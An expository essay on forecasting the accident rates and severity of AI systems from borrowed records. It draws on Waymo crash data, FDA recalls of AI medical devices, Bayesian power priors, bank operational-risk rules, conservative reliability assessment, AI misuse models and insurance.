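Waymo's rate is about a third of the human rate for all police-reportable crashes, under a fifth for injuries and about a twentieth for serious injuries. The simplest way to transfer a severity distribution, multiplying the human rate by the same ratio at every level of harm, therefore does not fit Waymo's record.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the last step. If the human share of injury crashes that are serious (58 in 1,024) also applied to Waymo's 183, about ten would have been serious. There were three, and the probability of so few is under 1%. The result is still fragile, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report and marks it "unknown" when it cannot get one in time. If three of the unknowns were serious, the total would be six, and the probability of so few would be about 11%.

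The estimated reduction in serious injuries has also risen over time. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives 85% over roughly the first 56 million miles. Waymo later reported 92%, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% after 220 million miles. The current figure is 95%. The reduction for all injuries stayed at 82% in the last three of these updates. Because each total includes the one before, the rise is weaker evidence of a trend than four separate results would be.

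The ratio is lower partly because many of the cars are empty. Nobody was inside the driverless car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. Jang found that 28% of fairly severe crashes injured somebody when the car was driverless, compared with 66% when a human was driving. For driverless cars with people in them, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. They cannot explain the drop in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

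Waymo's mix of crashes also differs from that of human drivers. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than its human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of human drivers'. In most of them, another driver hits the Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars struck the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

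A forecaster could use a separate human rate for each type of crash. For example, the rate at which human drivers are hit from behind may be a fair starting point for a new driverless fleet, because other people still cause those crashes. The rate at which human drivers run red lights is not a fair starting point, because software controls whether a driverless car stops.

### How many miles a comparison of deaths needs

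Deaths are too rare to appear separately in Waymo's results. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves on this measure. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse requires

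3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) = 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not settle the question before the cars went on sale.

Waymo's taxis now drive more than four million miles a week, some of them with nobody on board, and probably passed 275 million driverless miles in July 2026. The 275-million-mile threshold applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries. The distance needed also depends on how much safer the cars are. If they had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test as strict as the one requiring 11 billion miles would require only about 580 million, which the fleet would reach around the end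 of 2027 at its current pace.

A local benchmark changes the result again. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues were involved in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles. (This counts each vehicle in a fatal crash, so it isn't the same unit as RAND's.) At that rate, human drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles studied, so Waymo's record of none is very weak evidence that it is safer. Over 271.3 million miles they would have been in about six, so zero or one for Waymo would be a statistically significant improvement. But nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow streets probably have fewer deaths per mile. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result in the areas where it drives.

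### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices have no equivalent of mileage, so researchers count how many devices the manufacturer later recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, three-quarters of them for radiology. Manufacturers recalled 43 (4.8%), and half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

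*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices (6.3%). Many AI devices are too new to have had much chance of a recall, so the study also estimated the share recalled by the age of one year (3.4%), three years (6.5%) and five years (8.2%).

About 43% of the 182 recalls came in the first year after clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) comparison route. When most devices in a group are young, most of the recalls so far must be early ones, and that share will fall as the devices age, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that AI devices fail sooner. The estimates by age avoid this problem.

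Devices without a clinical study had more recalls in the data from Ren and colleagues.

| Clinical study before authorisation | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference probably exaggerates the benefit of clinical testing. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software, so the risk of recall depends heavily on the kind of device. After adjusting for this and other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no safety reports has a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty around both estimates is much larger than the gap between them. Having a study is also weak evidence of thorough testing. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled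 Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which identified the same 43 recalls, found that only four of the 13 recalled devices with a study had published details of the study's design.

### Wrong outputs that nobody reports

Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's MAUDE database and notices from regulators in 18 European countries for safety reports on each device. They found none for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that had been recalled.

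Reports about wrong results were especially scarce, and only 26 devices had one. Yet in the study of 950 devices, diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 recalls. Manufacturers evidently find many of these faults without such reports.

This is probably because a wrong output rarely looks like a device failure. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but when software fails to mark a tumour on a scan, the screen looks the same as it would for a healthy patient. If the radiologist also misses the tumour and signs the report, the error looks like a human one on paper. If the cancer appears a year later, the patient's doctors may put it down to a fast-growing disease. To suspect the software, they would have to find the old scan and check what the software had marked.

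Even then, they may see nothing to report. If the FDA authorised a tool on evidence that it finds 90% of tumours, the tool is performing as expected when it misses one in ten. MAUDE depends on somebody suspecting that a device contributed to harm, and a miss consistent with the advertised accuracy may not raise that suspicion.

In an invented example, a hospital group uses this tool on 100,000 scans a year, of which 1,000 show a tumour. The software misses 100 of them, and radiologists catch half of those, so fifty patients go home without a diagnosis. If doctors later re-examine the scans of ten and one doctor files a report, the database holds one report for 100 wrong outputs. Counting reports more carefully would not help, so the hospitals would do better to have specialists re-read a random sample of scans, much as trigger-tool reviewers do with patients' charts.

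### How well borrowed rates would have worked

Using the human injury-crash rate as a forecast for Waymo would have given a figure 5.6 times too high. A more careful forecaster might have waited for results from Phoenix, where Waymo first opened its driverless service to the public, calculated the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate there, and multiplied the human rate in each new city by that ratio. The table shows the results of this method, using Waymo's figures for injury crashes per million miles.

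| City | Human drivers | Forecast using Phoenix's ratio | Waymo's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.94 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 1.86 | 0.81 |

The forecast is nearly three times the actual rate in San Francisco and more than twice in Atlanta. Assuming Waymo's Phoenix rate of 0.56 in every city gives a closer estimate everywhere except Los Angeles. Human crash rates vary by a factor of more than three between these cities, while Waymo's vary by a factor of 1.7. Whatever makes San Francisco so much more dangerous for human drivers seems to affect Waymo's software much less.

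The data from Teoh and colleagues also favor forecasting from Phoenix's own crash rate rather than its ratio, although the ratio's error is in the opposite direction. With their benchmarks, Phoenix's ratio predicts 0.57 police-reportable crashes per million miles in San Francisco. The actual rate was 1.56, so Phoenix's own rate of 1.10 was closer. Switching between two reasonable benchmarks therefore changes the ratio method's forecast from far too pessimistic to far too optimistic.

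The sector's past rate was a better forecast for AI medical devices than for driverless cars. About 11% of the 510(k) devices in the study by Everhart and colleagues were later recalled, compared with 8.2% of AI devices within five years. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different lengths of time and count different recalls. The similarity may also have more to do with recalls than with AI, since the same regulator oversees both groups of devices and many of the same manufacturers make them.

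For driverless cars, human drivers' crash records predicted severity less well than frequency. A forecaster with the right number of injury crashes would still have expected about three times as many serious ones as occurred. That error overstated the harm, but it was measured on crashes that mostly happened one at a time. Human drivers' records contain no failures of a whole fleet at once, and Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to show how rare such failures are.

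Medical devices have hardly any severity record to compare. The 109 recalls for diagnostic or measurement errors covered about 935,000 units, or about 8,600 per recall, which indicates how widely one fault can spread. These counts don't show how many patients received a wrong result or what happened to them. A forecaster would have to estimate both from the number of scans each unit reads, how often the fault changes a result, and what clinical studies have found about the harm from a late diagnosis.

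## Combining borrowed and direct evidence into a forecast

When a new AI system goes into service, forecasters will usually have a long accident record from something similar and a short one from the system itself. They can combine the two with Bayesian statistics, using the borrowed record to set a starting estimate and the system's own record to revise it. They have to choose how much weight to give the borrowed record and how heavy a tail to assume, and in the invented example below these choices change the forecast about sixtyfold.

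### Discounting the borrowed record

Suppose the reference class had five failures in 10 million hours, and the AI system has had none in 200,000 hours. A failure here is any incident whose harm passes a set threshold.

Statisticians often discount an older record with a *power prior*, one of several methods that Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, review for clinical trials. The method starts from the likelihood of each possible failure rate, which is the probability that this rate would have produced the old record. It then raises the likelihood to a power w, the similarity weight, so that w = 1 counts the borrowed record in full and w = 0 ignores it. If λ is the failure rate per million hours,

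prior for λ ∝ (λ⁵ × e^(−10λ))^w × starting prior,

so the borrowed record counts as 5w failures in 10w million hours.

The starting prior describes what the forecaster believed before seeing either record. A common choice for someone who knows almost nothing is a Gamma distribution with shape 0.5, which acts like half a failure in no time at all. Adding the AI system's own record gives

estimated rate = (0.5 + 5w + 0) / (10w + 0.2).

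The last column below shows what happens if the system later reaches a million hours and has had three failures.

| Weight w | Estimate per million hours | 95% range | Estimate after three failures in a million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.19–1.07 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.02–3.1 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.002–12.6 | 3.5 |

Ignoring the reference class raises the estimate, even though the AI system has never failed, because 200,000 hours are too few to show that its failure rate is low. A system that failed ten times as often as the reference class would still have a 37% chance of running that long without a failure. At w = 0 the estimate of 2.5 comes entirely from the imaginary half failure in the starting prior, and the range is so wide that the estimate means very little.

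The weight given to borrowed evidence also determines how much the forecast changes after new failures. After three failures in a million hours, a forecaster who had given the borrowed evidence full weight would still expect fewer than one failure per million hours.

### Choosing the weight

The regulators' similarity criteria don't produce a number. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the best predictions on average. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. The best weight is

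w = d / (2N₀D + d),

where d is the number of quantities to estimate, N₀ is the size of the old record, and D measures how much the two systems differ per observation. For a single failure rate d is 1, and in the invented example

N₀D = 10 × (0.5 × ln(0.5/λ) − 0.5 + λ),

where λ is now the AI system's true rate. If that rate is twice the reference class's, the best weight is about 0.25. A weight of 0.1 is right if the AI system fails three times as often, or a little under a fifth as often.

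The formula needs the true rate, which is what the forecaster is trying to find out. It is still useful in reverse, because someone who picks a weight of 0.1 can check whether a threefold difference is the sort they had in mind. The choice need not be exact either. Reznik calculates that doubling the best weight adds only about 0.15 to the total log-loss for each quantity estimated. (The derivation assumes large samples, so with five failures it is a rough guide.)

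The weight w given to borrowed evidence should shrink as the borrowed record grows. If the AI system fails twice as often as the reference class, 10 million borrowed hours are worth about 2.5 million direct ones, but a billion are worth only 3.3 million, and further borrowing would not raise that figure. A forecaster who applied w = 0.1 to a billion hours of airline data would count them as 100 million direct hours, and the AI system's own failures would hardly affect the forecast for years. Reznik also finds that discounting a whole record is better than keeping a small sample of it at full weight, because the whole record gives a steadier estimate.

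Another approach is to treat the weight as unknown and estimate it from the data. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves that, for a broad family of models, the weight shrinks to zero as data accumulate if the two records differ at all, and does not converge to one even if they match perfectly. Reznik considers the shrinking correct, because a tiny weight on a huge record can still amount to millions of hours, but considers the failure to reach one a real loss.

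Chen and colleagues also describe a mixture method, in which the analyst assigns some probability to the borrowed record being relevant and the rest to a vague alternative. In a simplified version, suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that the AI system behaves like the reference class, and otherwise expects about five failures per million hours, with great uncertainty. The 200,000 hours without a failure raise that confidence only to 88%. Three failures in a million hours would instead lower it from 80% to 45% and give an estimate of 2.2 failures per million hours. A misleading record loses influence faster under this method than under a fixed weight close to one, but only once failures occur.

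### Adding severity

Suppose the forecaster wants the chance of a disaster that does more than 100 times the threshold harm. With a Pareto distribution, the share of failures that bad is 100^(−α), which is 0.1% if the tail exponent α is 1.5 and 2.5% if it is 0.8. An exponent of 0.8 gives a slightly lighter tail than analysts have found for cyber losses.

Write p for that share and T for the coming year's use in millions of hours. Averaging over the uncertainty in the failure rate gives

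chance of at least one such disaster = 1 − (B / (B + Tp))^A,

with A = 0.5 + 5w and B = 10w + 0.2. The table assumes that customers use the system for 10 million hours in the year.

| Weight w | Chance if α = 1.5 | Chance if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.83% | 17% |
| 0 | 2.4% | 33% |

The forecast chance of the disaster ranges from about 1 in 190 to 1 in 3, depending on the weight and the tail exponent. Changing the weight from 1 to 0 multiplies the chance by three to five, while changing the tail exponent multiplies it by 14 to 23. The exponent matters more here because the disaster is so far above the threshold. For harm only ten times the threshold, the two exponents give shares that differ by a factor of five, which is roughly the difference in failure rates between the highest and lowest weights.

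If both exponents seem equally likely, the forecaster should average the two chances, which gives 9% at w = 0.1. That figure depends almost entirely on the heavier tail. A reader who thinks the heavier tail implausible would put the risk below 1%, so the whole table is worth publishing beside the average.

A compromise is to borrow a "lookalike" severity distribution from ordinary machinery and, with a small probability ε, replace it with a heavy-tailed one to allow for much worse failures. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes this for AI components in a business process, such as a warehouse picking robot. If 95% of failures in the example had an exponent of 1.5 and 5% had 0.8, the share of disasters would rise from 0.1% to 0.22%.

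Perrier has experts choose ε and the heavy tail, and updates both as data arrive. Those data will come slowly. If ε is 1%, it takes about 70 failures to have an even chance of seeing one from the heavy tail.

### How banks use other banks' losses

Banks have a similar problem with operational losses, such as those from fraud and computer failures. Touzet and colleagues say the usual method is the loss distribution approach, which models how often losses occur and how large they are. Basel II, a set of international rules agreed in 2004, allowed large banks to use such models to calculate how much capital to hold. The capital had to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. No bank had nearly enough losses of its own to estimate that, so the rules required banks to also use other banks' losses, which they took from press reports or data-sharing groups.

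A loss at a global bank may be too large for a regional one, so analysts often rescale it:

scaled loss = other bank's loss × (own revenue / other bank's revenue)^b.

If losses scale with revenue raised to the power b, then b = 1 means they grow in proportion to revenue, and b = 0 means size makes no difference. In an early study, Jimmy Shih, Ali Samad-Khan and Pat Medapa (2000) found that losses grow much more slowly than revenue, and that revenue explained only about 5% of the variation in loss size. With b = 0.25 (an invented figure), an $80 million loss at a bank with 16 times the revenue scales down to $40 million at the smaller bank. Scaling cannot correct for differences in controls or for newspapers reporting mostly large losses.

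The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets these rules, replaced the internal models with a standard formula in reforms it agreed in 2017. It objected that the models were too complex and that banks built them too differently for anyone to compare the results. The formula starts from a measure of the bank's income and adjusts for its average losses over ten years. A bank with an income measure of €10 billion and average losses of €98 million a year needs €1.47 billion in capital. If its losses had been twice as high, it would need only 24% more. National regulators may also choose to ignore the loss record.

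The new formula is a crude guide to any one bank's risk, but a bank can't lower its requirement by choosing a loss distribution with a lighter tail. An AI developer that forecasts its own accident rate for a regulator would also be tempted to choose assumptions that lower the result, and the worked example shows how much those choices could lower it.

### Replacing a trusted system

Sometimes the reference class is just the one system being replaced. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask what a cautious assessor can conclude about the replacement's reliability. They measure reliability by the probability of failure on demand, such as the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown system fails when it is needed.

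An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, and few assessors could defend every detail of one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a few statements, such as "I am 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one". It then finds the prior that gives the worst result among all those consistent with the statements.

Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails once in 1,000 demands. In the worst case, the new system is exactly as bad with 90% probability and fails every time with 10% probability. Its expected probability of failure is then

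0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009.

Tests soon rule out such an extreme. In a similar example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Ten successful tests of the new system lower its worst-case probability of failure per demand to 0.005, and 1,000 lower it to just over 0.001. Even a million more could not bring it below 0.001, because a new system that is "no worse" than the old one may be exactly as bad. To get below 0.001, the assessor needs better evidence about the old system. If they are also 50% confident that the old system has no faults at all, 10,000 successful tests lower the worst case to about 0.00004.

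Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a seemingly cautious shortcut, in which an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one uses their beliefs about the old system's failure probability as the prior for the new one. This borrows the old evidence at full weight. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about 0.001. After 100,000 successful demands on the new system, the shortcut gives about 9 failures per million demands, but the conservative method gives 26. The conservative method uses a worst-case prior, in which the new system is only as good as the old one if the old one was good, and is better if the old one was bad, but only by enough to have a fair chance of passing the tests.

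The conservative figure is an upper limit, not a forecast. A regulator can use it to decide whether to approve a reactor's shutdown system, but an insurer who used it to set prices would charge far too much. Littlewood and colleagues accept that it may be too pessimistic for some safety arguments, and suggest using it to see how optimistic another model is.

It is harder to justify the 90% confidence that a replacement is no worse. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) know of no case in which anyone has put a number on that belief, but in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* they describe what could support one. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system, the combination should fail only where the old system would have failed anyway, so confidence can be very high. If they have fixed known faults, confidence should depend on how often similar fixes have made things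 worse. By that standard, a chatbot developer that had to withdraw one update in five could hardly claim more than 80% confidence in the next one.

The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment that the assessor believes is no harsher than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues mention Ariane 5 as a case where that belief was wrong. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to the worst-case probability that software will handle a future series of demands without failing.

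### How forecasters model AI risk

In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues published a survey of risk modelling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They conclude that all five sectors combine probabilities with pass-or-fail requirements. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes further and rejects probabilistic estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them.

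The conclusion fits cybersecurity less well, since the survey's main example there is a system for scoring the severity of software flaws, which provides no guarantees. The comparison still shows a gap in AI, because engineers can calculate whether a hull will withstand a given pressure, but nobody can yet make a similar calculation for a large language model. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research on AI systems that developers can prove are safe. They also sketch an arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a limit set in advance. Experience with banks suggests that regulators would need to make many of the modelling choices themselves.

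Most recent quantitative models of AI risk concern deliberate misuse. Jackson and colleagues describe a six-step method that Malcolm Murray and colleagues published in 2025. It breaks an attack into stages, takes a baseline from historical data, and asks experts how much AI changes each stage. For instance, suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 12 attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim $1 million. The baseline is

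100 × 12 × 0.02 × $1 million = $24 million a year.

If experts think AI raises the number of attempts to 18 and the success rate to 3%, the expected loss becomes $54 million. (These figures are invented.) In practice, each expert gives a range, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from these ranges to produce a distribution of losses.

The experts need something concrete to judge. In a study that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly hard test problems. For each problem, they estimated the probability that attackers with a language model able to solve it would complete a particular step in an attack. A companion project by Steve Barrett and colleagues applied the approach to several types of cyberattack, using both human experts and language models simulating experts. The project found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack,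 though for different reasons.

Most of these models assume that their inputs are independent. Suppose AI is equally likely to double the number of attempts or leave it unchanged, and the same is true of the success rate. If the two are independent, there is a 25% chance that both double and losses reach $96 million. If the same skill drives both, the chance is closer to 50%. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related in this way.

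Bayesian networks can represent such links, but they need many more estimates. Some of the same researchers have used these networks to decide when a risk crosses a limit. If an outcome has ten yes-or-no causes, those causes can combine in 1,024 ways, and in the general case each combination needs its own probability.

These models are hard to check against past incidents because reports of the damage vary widely between sources. Jackson and colleagues add that as criminals come to use AI routinely, there will be fewer attacks without it to serve as a baseline.

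### What insurers do

Insurers must price these risks or refuse them. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold cover since 2018 for AI models that perform worse than their developers promised. These policies have a measurable trigger and a maximum payment, which limit the insurer's extreme losses. Other insurers are limiting their exposure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the US market, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective January 2026. Insurers are cautious partly because a shared fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

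Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a liability scheme for AI catastrophes modelled on the one for nuclear power. The developer of a frontier model would be solely liable for a catastrophe, even if it had not been negligent, up to a legal cap. Developers would have to insure against this liability, because otherwise damages larger than a company's assets would be no deterrent. Trout expects insurers to respond by modelling the causes of accidents, monitoring developers and pressing for stricter rules. This seems plausible because the cap limits the insurer's loss, but the cap also means that premiums would not reflect harm above it.

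### Comparing forecasts with what happens

Forecasters can disagree widely even when they use the same data. Abraham and colleagues projected the number of deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database over 12 months, using records up to September 2025. They adjusted the counts for the latest months to allow for late reports and fitted three standard statistical models.

| Model | Incidents a month | 95% interval | What the model assumes |
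|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5–12 | Incidents settle at a new, higher level |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12–21 | The recent growth continues |
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0–6 | The peak has passed |

The highest and lowest intervals do not overlap. Each interval shows how uncertain the forecast is if its model is right, and leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. Abraham and colleagues give the average, 9.3, as a central estimate for planning, but it lies outside two of the three intervals. If incidents were independent, a monthly count averaging 9.3 would have a variance of about 9 from chance alone. The disagreement between the models adds another 32. An interval that includes both sources of variance would therefore run from about 0 to 21.

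Projections like these are at least easy to score after a year, for example with log-loss. The score would measure how well each model predicted the number of incidents in the database, but not their severity, because a demonstration video and a multimillion-dollar fraud each count as one incident.

Forecasts of severe events take much longer to test. Log-loss is a *proper* scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 2%, and the second is right. Each quiet year gives the first forecaster a slightly better score, and there is an 82% chance that ten years pass without a disaster. A single disaster would outweigh the first forecaster's gains from 68 quiet years. On average, it would take more than 750 years of observing one system before the scores favoured the better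 forecaster by 20 to 1. Observing 1,000 systems for a year could provide as much evidence, but only if they did not share faults.

The parts of a forecast can be tested sooner than the whole. In the worked example, the forecast for the next 10 million hours is about 5, 8 or 25 failures, depending on which of the three weights is used, so one year of data would largely show whether ignoring the reference class was a mistake. Testing the tail exponent takes only a little longer. If the harm from each failure is recorded as an amount, 12 to 19 failures are enough on average to favour the right exponent, 0.8 or 1.5, by 20 to 1. This test works only if a single Pareto curve describes both ordinary failures and disasters, which nobody can check until disasters happen.
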